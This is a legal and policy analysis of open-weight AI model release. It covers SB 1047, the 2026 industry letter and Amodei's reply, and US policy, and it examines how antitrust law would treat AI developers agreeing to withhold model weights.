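A safety test can still favour closed models, depending on how examiners treat safeguards. If they test each model as customers will receive it, a closed model with good filters may pass, while an open model with the same abilities would fail because users can remove its filters. If the examiners turn all safeguards off, both models fail, and customers lose a closed model that might have been safe to sell. Testing models as customers will receive them makes more sense for safety, but it would leave the most capable models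 to closed developers.

A model that writes software well is probably also good at finding flaws in it. A strict test of cyber capabilities might therefore hold back open models in programming, where customers want models close to the best and where competition with closed developers is most needed.

Tiered release is a compromise in which developers keep their most capable models closed and publish weaker ones. The Manhattan Institute proposed a version of it in October 2026. Leading developers would regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent risk evaluations, and in return would get legal protection to cooperate on security. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the developers' most valuable technology. The institute admits that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow.

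That range probably includes models about as capable as the best ones outsiders have already published, since these would add little risk. Start-ups would get a dependable supply of American models, as the institute hopes. They would still be several months behind anyone who could pay for the best closed models, but open models have lagged by about that much anyway.

### The dispute over SB 1047

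In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that would have applied to both open and closed models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to test these models, write a safety plan, have a way to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

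Because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's machines, legislators limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled. A developer that had published a model carelessly could still have been liable for what others did with it. Opponents, including Meta, argued that this liability would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. Wiener answered that he was asking only the largest developers to do the safety testing they had already promised.

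Commercial interest explains some of the positions. Meta, which published its Llama models, opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which fund start-ups that build on other companies' models. But OpenAI opposed it too, although its main models were closed and the bill might have burdened its open competitors more. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and it would have had to comply with the bill itself. Anthropic, another closed developer, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

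The bill would have had less immediate effect on open models than the dispute suggested. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, well under half the threshold. The bill would therefore not have covered the most powerful open-weight model of that summer, though it might have covered its successors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. NTIA had similar doubts about numerical thresholds, noting that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not forbid them from releasing weights.

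### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over open weights intensified again when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on July 24, 2026, with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

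The signatories made much the same argument as Khan about competition at every layer of the industry. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which shifts the burden of proof from those who favor release to those who favor waiting. That is reasonable for harms that society can recover from, but much less so for a harm that could kill a great many people the first time it occurs.

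Many signatories had a commercial interest in open weights. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models bring Nvidia more chip customers than a handful of leading developers could. Microsoft rents out the computing power to run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why Google and OpenAI joined within days, since both depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes. However, both also publish some smaller models.

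Amodei replied on July 27. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He argued that such a ban would protect American AI developers from competition without stopping misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using the models for crime.

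He disagreed with the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, and wanted each model tested before release to settle the question. Hugging Face's experience does not refute his view, because it involved a cyber attack, where defenders could use the same kind of tool as the attackers and work at the same speed.

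Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic. Besides mandatory testing, he wanted to keep powerful chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. Both measures would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Testing is less obviously in the company's interest, since its own models would have to pass too, but Anthropic would gain if examiners gave closed models credit for their filters. Amodei gave national security reasons for all three measures, and those reasons could be sound even if the measures benefit his company.

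### What the US government has decided since

The federal government has so far not restricted American open models. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The reviews are voluntary, and in August the White House decided to exempt open models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covers open models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

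The exemption spares open developers a delay that their closed competitors are asked to accept, which fits Khan's hope that open models will increase competition. It is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can withdraw an open model after a mistake. The White House may have reasoned that open models were less capable than the leading closed ones. That was true in August, but it is a reason to exempt weaker models, whether open or closed, and it will no longer apply to open models if they catch up.

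The administration has been less friendly to Chinese models. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were considering in November whether to make American companies disclose their use of these models, but had not restricted the models or punished their developers. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican House committee chairs, wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models and to give American open developers more computing power. A White House official said that month that the administration's long-standing policy was "strong support" for open-weight models.

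The Commerce Department tightened chip controls with a November rule. The rule requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips to data centres worldwide that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. This might lengthen the outsider's lag in the hold example, but it does not stop any American company from publishing a model. The department also rescinded a 2025 rule that had restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights.

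Congress may take a different view in 2027, after Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what AI legislation the party would pursue. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes restrictions on open models, arguing that they would endanger innovation and liberty more than the models endanger security. A licensing law could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. For now, any American developers who withhold their weights for safety do so by choice or by agreement with each other.

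## When release restrictions count as an agreement among firms

Suppose three American developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each finish a capable model but don't publish its weights. A start-up that hoped to download one is equally badly off whatever the reason, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if the developers promised each other to wait. A court would then decide whether that promise was lawful. If each developer decided alone, or if Congress ordered all three to wait, there would be no agreement among them for Section 1 to forbid.

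### One developer decides alone

American companies may generally choose whom they deal with. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a soap maker could announce that it would refuse to supply dealers who undercut its suggested prices, and then do so, as long as it acted independently and was not trying to create or keep a monopoly. Alder may likewise announce that it will sell access to its model and never publish the weights.

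Even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon gave competing telephone companies poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing could discourage investment, require judges to set prices and terms, and bring competitors into negotiations where they might collude. The point about investment applies strongly to model weights, which are expensive to produce and almost free to copy.

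The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because the company seemed willing to give up sales to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of Section 2 liability.

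A developer that publishes its models for years and then stops has also ended a practice others relied on, as in Khan's "open-first, closed-later" warning. But it was not selling the downloads, so it gives up less by stopping, and start-ups keep the models they already have. In 2021, Judge James Boasberg rejected the part of the FTC's case based on Khan's own example, Facebook's denial of platform access to competitors. He found that such a policy was not illegal in itself and that the specific refusals were too old to justify an injunction.

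Section 2 is more likely to apply when a powerful company attaches a condition to its refusal to deal. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a dominant local newspaper broke the law by turning away advertisers who also used a nearby radio station. A developer with similar power might break the law by denying its closed model to any cloud company that also hosted a competitor's open one. But a plaintiff would struggle to prove that much power while several developers compete for the lead.

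### Several developers make the same choice

Alder, Birch and Cedar would still not have an agreement if each merely knew that the others were keeping their weights private. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), every major film distributor refused to supply new releases to a suburban cinema in Baltimore. Each could explain that a downtown cinema would attract a larger audience. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy. Closed developers can explain their choice just as simply, because they charge for access to their models and would lose business to hosting companies if they published the weights.

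*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to start. Customers had sued regional telephone companies for staying out of each other's territories. The customers quoted a chief executive's public remark that entering a competitor's territory might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its territory. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not just parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy.

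Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". For a decision to withhold weights, it might look like this:

| Evidence | Why it suggests an agreement | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding costs each developer money unless the others do it too | A developer would want a promise before taking the loss | It fears lawsuits, or believes the model is dangerous |
| Developers privately exchange release dates or the criteria for release | Each can check that the others will wait | They are fixing a security flaw that affects an upcoming model |
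| All three stop publishing within days of a private meeting | The timing is hard to put down to chance | A serious attack that week alarmed all of them |
| One developer complains to another that it has released too early | Competitors do not normally owe each other restraint | It is warning the other about a specific danger |

To illustrate the first kind of evidence, suppose each developer earns $100 million a year from services built around its open models. If Alder alone stopped publishing, it would lose $60 million as customers moved to Birch's and Cedar's models. If all three stopped, many customers would have to buy access to closed models instead, and each developer would gain $40 million. Stopping makes commercial sense for Alder only if the other two also stop, so a court would ask what made Alder confident that they would.

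Alder may not have cared about the $60 million. A developer that thinks its model could help someone build a biological weapon may accept a loss without any promise from its competitors. This safety motive makes the plus factor weaker than it would be in a case about cement prices. Companies in a small market can also guess correctly that others will follow their lead, which is not an agreement either. To get to trial, a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

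The four subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the pace of AI development must also meet these standards. Besides the chief executives' statements of September 12, their complaint cites a July 2026 statement signed by senior employees of several leading developers. According to the Associated Press, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that a company would lose by slowing down alone. But the signatories were asking the government to support a global effort, and companies may lawfully make such a request together. The plaintiffs accept that each company may choose on its own to slow down.

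The chief executives' public support for Amodei's essay shows a shared goal, but the plaintiffs need to show that the companies committed to acting on it. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, The Indian Express reported. Such contacts give competitors an opportunity to agree, but their legal significance depends on what the participants said. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That decision does not establish an agreement, and the lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the publication of weights.

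### A shared body can connect the developers

Companies can reach an agreement without speaking to each other directly. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double bill. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but all eight complied in substance. The Supreme Court held that a court could infer an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

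Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The cinema chain was the hub, its dealings with each distributor were the spokes, and the understanding among the distributors was the rim. Without that understanding, there would have been only separate deals. In a later case, the FTC found that Toys "R" Us had persuaded toy makers to withhold certain toys from warehouse clubs, partly by assuring each that its competitors would do the same. The toy makers had wanted to sell to the clubs, and none wanted to be the only one to stop. An appeals court upheld the FTC's decision in 2000.

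A shared evaluator could become a hub in the same way. If an evaluator tests Alder's model and advises Alder not to publish it, the advice does not link Alder to Birch or Cedar, even if both receive similar advice. But if the evaluator tells Alder that the others will wait provided that Alder does, and Alder then waits, the three developers may have an agreement.

This risk is easier to manage if evaluators don't share what they learn at one company with the others. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei has proposed giving organisations such as METR, which tests advanced models, lasting, employee-like access inside AI companies. An evaluator with such access to several developers would know a great deal about their unreleased models. The FTC is investigating METR along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). But the investigation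 concerns possible harm to consumers, and the agency has not said it found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on safety. Its board consists of one executive from each company, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Companies may legally belong to such a body and discuss safety there. To find an unlawful agreement, a court would need evidence that the members used the Forum to commit themselves to a restriction.

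In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, including testing models and improving safeguards, and none is about setting prices or release dates.

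Two parts of the agreement come closer to decisions about release. A member that describes a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may give its competitors a hint about its next product. Members may also use shared information to write their internal safety policies, which can affect what they publish. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the public knows few details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can do little to check this claim. The paper lists an agreement to pause development as a separate form of cooperation from sharing information, and the Forum has announced only the sharing.

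In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Each company can use this information to decide for itself which accounts to block, but a joint decision about whom to refuse would be an agreement.

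### What the safety frameworks say about open weights

All six members have published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If the frameworks contained the same promise to withhold weights, a plaintiff could present them as signs of a common plan. The Forum's report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes much common structure but no such promise. The frameworks set thresholds at which a company would restrict development or deployment, and the exact thresholds vary. Meta judges a model's risk separately for closed deployment, limited release and open-weight release, so it could decide that a model is safe to offer through an API but too dangerous to publish.

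Another report in the series, on safeguards, notes that developers of open-weight models "may have different practices" from those that sell access through an API. Frontier Model Forum members include both kinds of developer. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that 11 companies' policies cover the security of model weights. This commitment to protect weights from theft does not stop a company from publishing them. Meta and Nvidia are among the 11, and both have published many models.

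*The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to common capability thresholds, and that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model may be released. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the differences the Forum describes. The second would be a serious concern if developers made one threshold binding on everyone, including companies that had no part in choosing it.

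A framework can also make one developer's decision depend on what another does. Some developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of models already available, so Alder might publish its weights once Birch has published an equivalent model. Alder can do this by watching the market. But if Alder promised Birch to withhold its weights for as long as Birch did, its decision would depend on Birch's because of an agreement.

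### An invitation that nobody accepts

If Alder proposes a joint hold and the others ignore it, there is no agreement and Section 1 does not apply. The FTC can still treat the proposal as an unfair method of competition under Section 5. In 2006, it accused Valassis of inviting its only American competitor in publishing newspaper coupon booklets to end a price war. On a conference call with investors, Valassis's chief executive had said the company would stop undercutting the competitor to win its customers, but would start again if the competitor did not reciprocate.

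Companies in such cases usually settle, as Valassis did, so the courts have had little opportunity to test the FTC's theory. But the case shows that a company can invite collusion in public. A developer that explains why it is withholding its own weights gives customers and investors useful information. If it adds that it will keep withholding them only if two named competitors do the same, that looks more like an offer. Asking Congress to require everyone to wait is different because the request is addressed to the government.

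### When the government decides, or companies ask it to

If Congress ordered Alder, Birch and Cedar to withhold certain weights, they would be following the order rather than an agreement among themselves. The law also protects companies that jointly ask for such an order. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the purpose is to harm competitors. In *Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials.

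This protection, known as *Noerr-Pennington*, covers selfish as well as public-spirited lobbying. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that leading AI developers might lobby strategically to keep newcomers out. If developers jointly asked for a ban on open weights for that purpose, the request would normally still be protected. The industry's July 2026 letter in favour of open weights was protected too. Even the plaintiffs in the subscribers' lawsuit do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

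In comments to NIST, the federal standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked that guidance on powerful models be consistent with NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which had advised against immediate restrictions on open weights.

*Noerr-Pennington* has three limits that matter here. First, it does not cover shams, in which a company uses a government process to harm a competitor without really seeking the result. It would not protect Alder if it filed a series of baseless complaints just to delay Cedar's releases.

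*Noerr-Pennington* also does not cover a boycott meant to pressure the government. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to ask for more money, but the Supreme Court held that their joint refusal to work was illegal. Developers could jointly ask Congress for a licensing law, but could not rely on the doctrine if they agreed to withhold their weights until Congress passed it.

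The last limit concerns private standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private association's safety code, which many local governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity because people with a financial interest had made the decision in a private body. Developers who wrote a standard against open weights could also be denied immunity, even if they expected governments to adopt the standard later.

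A voluntary accord gives companies less antitrust protection than a law because each company still chooses whether to take part. President Trump called the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally" binding, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If developers all promised in such an accord to withhold weights, the presence of officials would not make the promise law. The developers' signatures on the same document could even help a plaintiff prove that they had agreed.

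Oil companies tried a similar defence in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), after they jointly bought surplus gasoline to raise its price. They argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that informal approval by government employees gave them no immunity. An administration that encouraged developers to withhold weights would be unlikely to sue them for it, but a later administration or the developers' customers could.

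## Whether an agreement to withhold weights would be judged exclusionary

Even if a plaintiff proves that several developers agreed to withhold weights, the court must still decide whether the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. An agreement that limits only the developers who made it is mainly collusive. It becomes exclusionary when the developers also make it harder for outsiders to publish models or for customers to get them.

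Suppose five developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir, together make 85% of the sales of frontier models, the most capable on the market. All five make their money selling access to closed models, but Alder and Birch have also each published the weights of a slightly weaker model every year, which hosting companies sell cheaply and start-ups build on. A sixth developer, Willow, is small and publishes everything it makes.

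### How closely a court would look

If the five agreed not to undercut each other on price so that all could afford safety research, their good intentions would not be a defense. Felstead gives a similar example. Price fixing falls under the per se rule, so the plaintiff need only prove that the agreement exists, and the five may not argue that their prices were fair or the research worthwhile. In the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), Justice Clarence Thomas explained that the rule covers a small group of agreements that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Nearly all of these are agreements between competitors, and agreements to limit output usually qualify.

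Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved this benefit in a less harmful way.

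In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on what colleges could give them. The trial court found that colleges would have paid more without the limits, which established the harm (Hovenkamp 2021). The NCAA, which runs college sports, answered that fans value college sport because it differs from professional sport. The court accepted this, but found that colleges could preserve the difference while still paying for things like graduate school. It struck down the limits on educational benefits and left the limits on other pay in place. The Supreme Court agreed, but added that defendants need not choose the least restrictive means available, so a plaintiff cannot defeat an agreement just by proposing a slightly less restrictive one.

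Most plaintiffs never get that far. Law professors told the Court in *Alston* that about 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 had ended because the plaintiff failed to prove substantial harm. In *American Express*, governments showed that merchants were paying higher card fees, but they lost because they had not shown harm to the market for card transactions as a whole. The Supreme Court noted that the number of transactions had grown by 30% in five years. The five developers would make a similar argument, since AI use is growing quickly. The plaintiff would have to show that customers would have paid less, or had better models to choose from, if Alder and Birch had kept publishing their weights.

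The five would also want the court to define the market broadly. They make 85% of frontier sales, but their share would be much lower if the market included weaker models, where Vipra and Korinek expected competition to be intense. *American Express* gives the plaintiff some help, because the Court said there that it had not needed a precise market definition in earlier cases about competitors who agreed not to compete.

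The quick look falls between the per se rule and the full rule of reason. A court may use it when anyone with a basic understanding of economics could see that an agreement is likely to harm customers. The court then presumes harm and immediately asks the defendants to justify the agreement. Feng (2022) argues that *Alston* also allows courts to uphold an agreement after a quick look. Two start-ups that each hold 1% of the market might benefit from that, but five developers that together hold 85% could not expect to.

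Courts are also more lenient when competitors agree to a limit that makes a legitimate joint project work. Lawyers call such a limit an ancillary restraint, and in *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the federal agencies to clarify the doctrine. If the five tested a new model together and promised not to publish its weights until the tests ended, they could defend the promise as part of the testing. That defense would not cover a promise that lasted long after the tests ended.

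### What harm a plaintiff could claim

Under the collusive theory, the five harm buyers because they no longer compete to offer something buyers want. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges challenged NCAA rules that limited how many football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams have to agree on some things before they can play each other. It still found the limits illegal, since they reduced the number of games viewers could watch and the NCAA had no good justification for them.

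The closest case for withheld weights may be *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Health insurers asked dentists for patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate, and a group of dentists agreed to refuse. The Court upheld the FTC's decision against them without requiring proof that prices had risen. Competitors who agree to withhold part of what customers want are refusing to compete, even if each still sets its own prices. The five likewise could not escape liability just because they still competed on the price of access to their closed models.

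Antitrust law may cover an agreement to withhold weights even though weights are usually free. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free credit, and the Supreme Court condemned the agreement under the per se rule. Wholesalers had competed for customers by offering free credit, so withdrawing it in effect raised the price. A developer may similarly publish a free model to win customers for its other services.

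On the exclusionary theory, the five weaken companies that depend on open weights or publish them. The Supreme Court ruled against such an arrangement in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress makers who objected to cheap copies of their designs had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked them, and ran their own tribunals to enforce the agreement. The Court refused to consider whether the copying justified the boycott. It said that even if the copying had been illegal, the dress makers could not band together to punish it themselves.

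The Court later became more cautious about applying the per se rule to boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop, and the Court would not apply the rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. The boycotts that courts condemn outright usually involve powerful companies that cut a competitor off from an essential supply or market, with no plausible claim that this improves efficiency.

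Companies can use a technical standard to exclude a competitor without openly boycotting it. The steel-pipe makers in *Allied Tube* intended to do this when they voted to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code. The Court observed that companies that agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make or buy certain products. Courts allow such agreements because standards can make products safer and more compatible. But the standard must be based on the merits of the products, and the procedure must prevent companies with a financial interest from biasing the result.

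A current dispute over Anthropic's Mythos Preview model shows how withholding could lead to exclusion. Anthropic gave exclusive access to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium it set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. aicentral cites an April 2026 analysis on the website ProMarket which argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. Companies outside the consortium may have been at a disadvantage. But the boycott cases would not fit well if Anthropic alone decided who could use its model, though they would fit better if members had agreed among themselves to keep their competitors out.

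### Safety as a defence

The five would probably say that they withheld weights because publishing them was too dangerous. The greatest obstacle to this defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that an engineer who won a job with a low bid might do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that judges could not consider whether engineering should be an exception.

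The case for withholding weights can easily sound the same. Vipra and Korinek warned that competitive pressure might lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. If the five said they had agreed to stop publishing weights to escape this pressure, they would be telling the judge that competition itself was dangerous. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to accept that argument from any industry.

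A defence based on the product would be stronger. The engineers banned price bids for every project, however simple or safe, whereas the five could say that they had agreed only not to publish models that help people make weapons, and that they still competed in every other way. The Supreme Court left some room for this defence in the engineers' case when it said that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition. A safety standard can promote competition by giving customers confidence in a product from a company they don't know. A bank might be more willing to use Willow's model if it had passed the same test as Alder's.

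Lower courts have accepted defences of this kind. In *Consolidated Metal Products* (1988), a company complained that an oil industry association had been slow to certify its new type of pump rod. An appeals court applied the rule of reason and ruled for the association, noting that oil companies were free to buy uncertified rods. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), another appeals court sent back a case about elite universities that had agreed on how much financial aid to offer. The trial judge had condemned the agreement after a quick look, and the appeals court wanted a fuller examination of the claim that the agreement gave poor students more choice and improved education.

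The Supreme Court was less receptive in *Alston*, where it refused to make an exception for agreements that serve social goals other than competition. It said that anyone who wanted such an exception should ask Congress. The law firm Snell & Wilmer notes that the Court gave companies considerable latitude in their business agreements, but did not let them escape scrutiny by calling a restraint a feature of the product. The five would therefore need evidence that their agreement made AI services better or more trustworthy for customers, and could not simply call their product "responsibly withheld AI".

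Felstead suggests that a court might still treat frontier AI differently, because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought or sold a model. The second reason is weak on its own. A badly designed bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court said that large projects affecting public safety did not justify an exception. A better distinction is that bridges already have to meet building codes, whereas no institution, as Anthropic has acknowledged, has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous. A judge might sympathise but still tell the developers that it was up to Congress to create such an institution.

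Saving lives is the most important reason for withholding weights, but a judge who accepts that withholding them does save lives may still be unable to count that benefit under the rule of reason, because it goes to the public while the harm falls on companies that buy and use models. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *NCAA v. Alston* argues that Supreme Court precedent forbids judges to excuse harm in one market because of benefits in another. In *Alston*, the Court let the NCAA weigh benefits to fans against harm to athletes, but only because the athletes had not objected. Brunell (2018) lists the rule against counting such benefits among the points that *American Express* left uncertain.

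A court that counted the reduced risk of disaster as a benefit would have to weigh it against the harm to customers. Suppose the agreement costs customers $2 billion a year, and publishing the weights would raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The expected loss from publishing would be $5 billion a year, so the agreement would do more good than harm. If publishing raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and the agreement would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster well enough to tell these two cases apart.

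It is also unclear whether a judge may weigh benefits against harm if the plaintiff has failed to identify a less harmful alternative. In his dissent from the Supreme Court's *American Express* decision, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a plaintiff could perhaps win by showing that an agreement's legitimate aim did not outweigh the harm. Weighing would be risky for the five because they would have to put a number on a danger they could describe only in general terms.

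### Two agreements among carmakers

Governments have twice taken action against carmakers for jointly limiting a technology. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the country's four largest carmakers and their trade association over pollution-control devices. The companies had shared their patents without charging each other, but the government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to introduce them only at the same time.

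According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers found that they could fit the controls to their 1966 models after all. They settled later in 1969 without admitting they had broken the law. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents for free. Because they settled, no court decided whether such an agreement was illegal per se.

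In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for a similar agreement. The two companies and Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel, had developed systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. For more than five years, they avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required, partly by agreeing on the size of the AdBlue tanks. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without any price fixing or division of markets.

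The Commission objected to only some of the companies' technical cooperation. It allowed them, for example, to standardise the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank and to develop software together. If courts drew a similar line for AI, the five could share a method for testing models but could not agree on how capable their published models would be.

Plaintiffs could cite both cases to show that competitors can restrain trade by agreeing on how or when to release a technology. But European law does not bind American courts, and the 1969 settlement is not a precedent. The carmakers also had a much weaker justification, because they were holding back a technology that protected public health, while the five would be holding back one that might endanger it. The five's motives would therefore be easier to defend, but a start-up that wanted a model would still go without it.

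### Four versions of the agreement

The five developers could make several different promises about their weights.

| What the five agree | Main harm | Justification | Less restrictive alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them will publish weights | Customers lose the cheap models Alder and Birch used to publish | No one can recall dangerous weights | Share safety findings and let each developer decide |
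| They will also get large cloud companies to refuse to host outsiders' open models | Willow loses customers | Outsiders may publish dangerous models | Let each cloud company set its own rules and act on misuse |
| They will not publish any model that fails an independent capability test open to all | A biased or expensive test could keep competitors out | Only dangerous models stay private | Publish test results without a binding promise |
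| They will wait 12 months before publishing any model | Published models are a year older when customers get them | Defenders have time to prepare | Delay only dangerous models, and only until others publish equivalents |

#### A promise that binds only the five

If the five simply promise each other not to publish weights, the court might apply the per se rule. Felstead sees a considerable risk of this for any agreement between developers to limit the supply of models. The five would answer that they had not reduced output, because anyone could still buy access to their models, and had only agreed on one way of selling them. They would add that judges have no experience with such agreements, which is a recognised reason not to apply the per se rule.

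These arguments might persuade a judge to use a quick look instead, but they probably would not save the agreement. The dentists also continued to treat patients after agreeing to withhold the X-rays. An API is not a substitute for customers who want to run a model on their own machines or move it to a cheaper host. The five would likely lose if they had no way of telling dangerous models from harmless ones, but it is much less certain which test the court would use.

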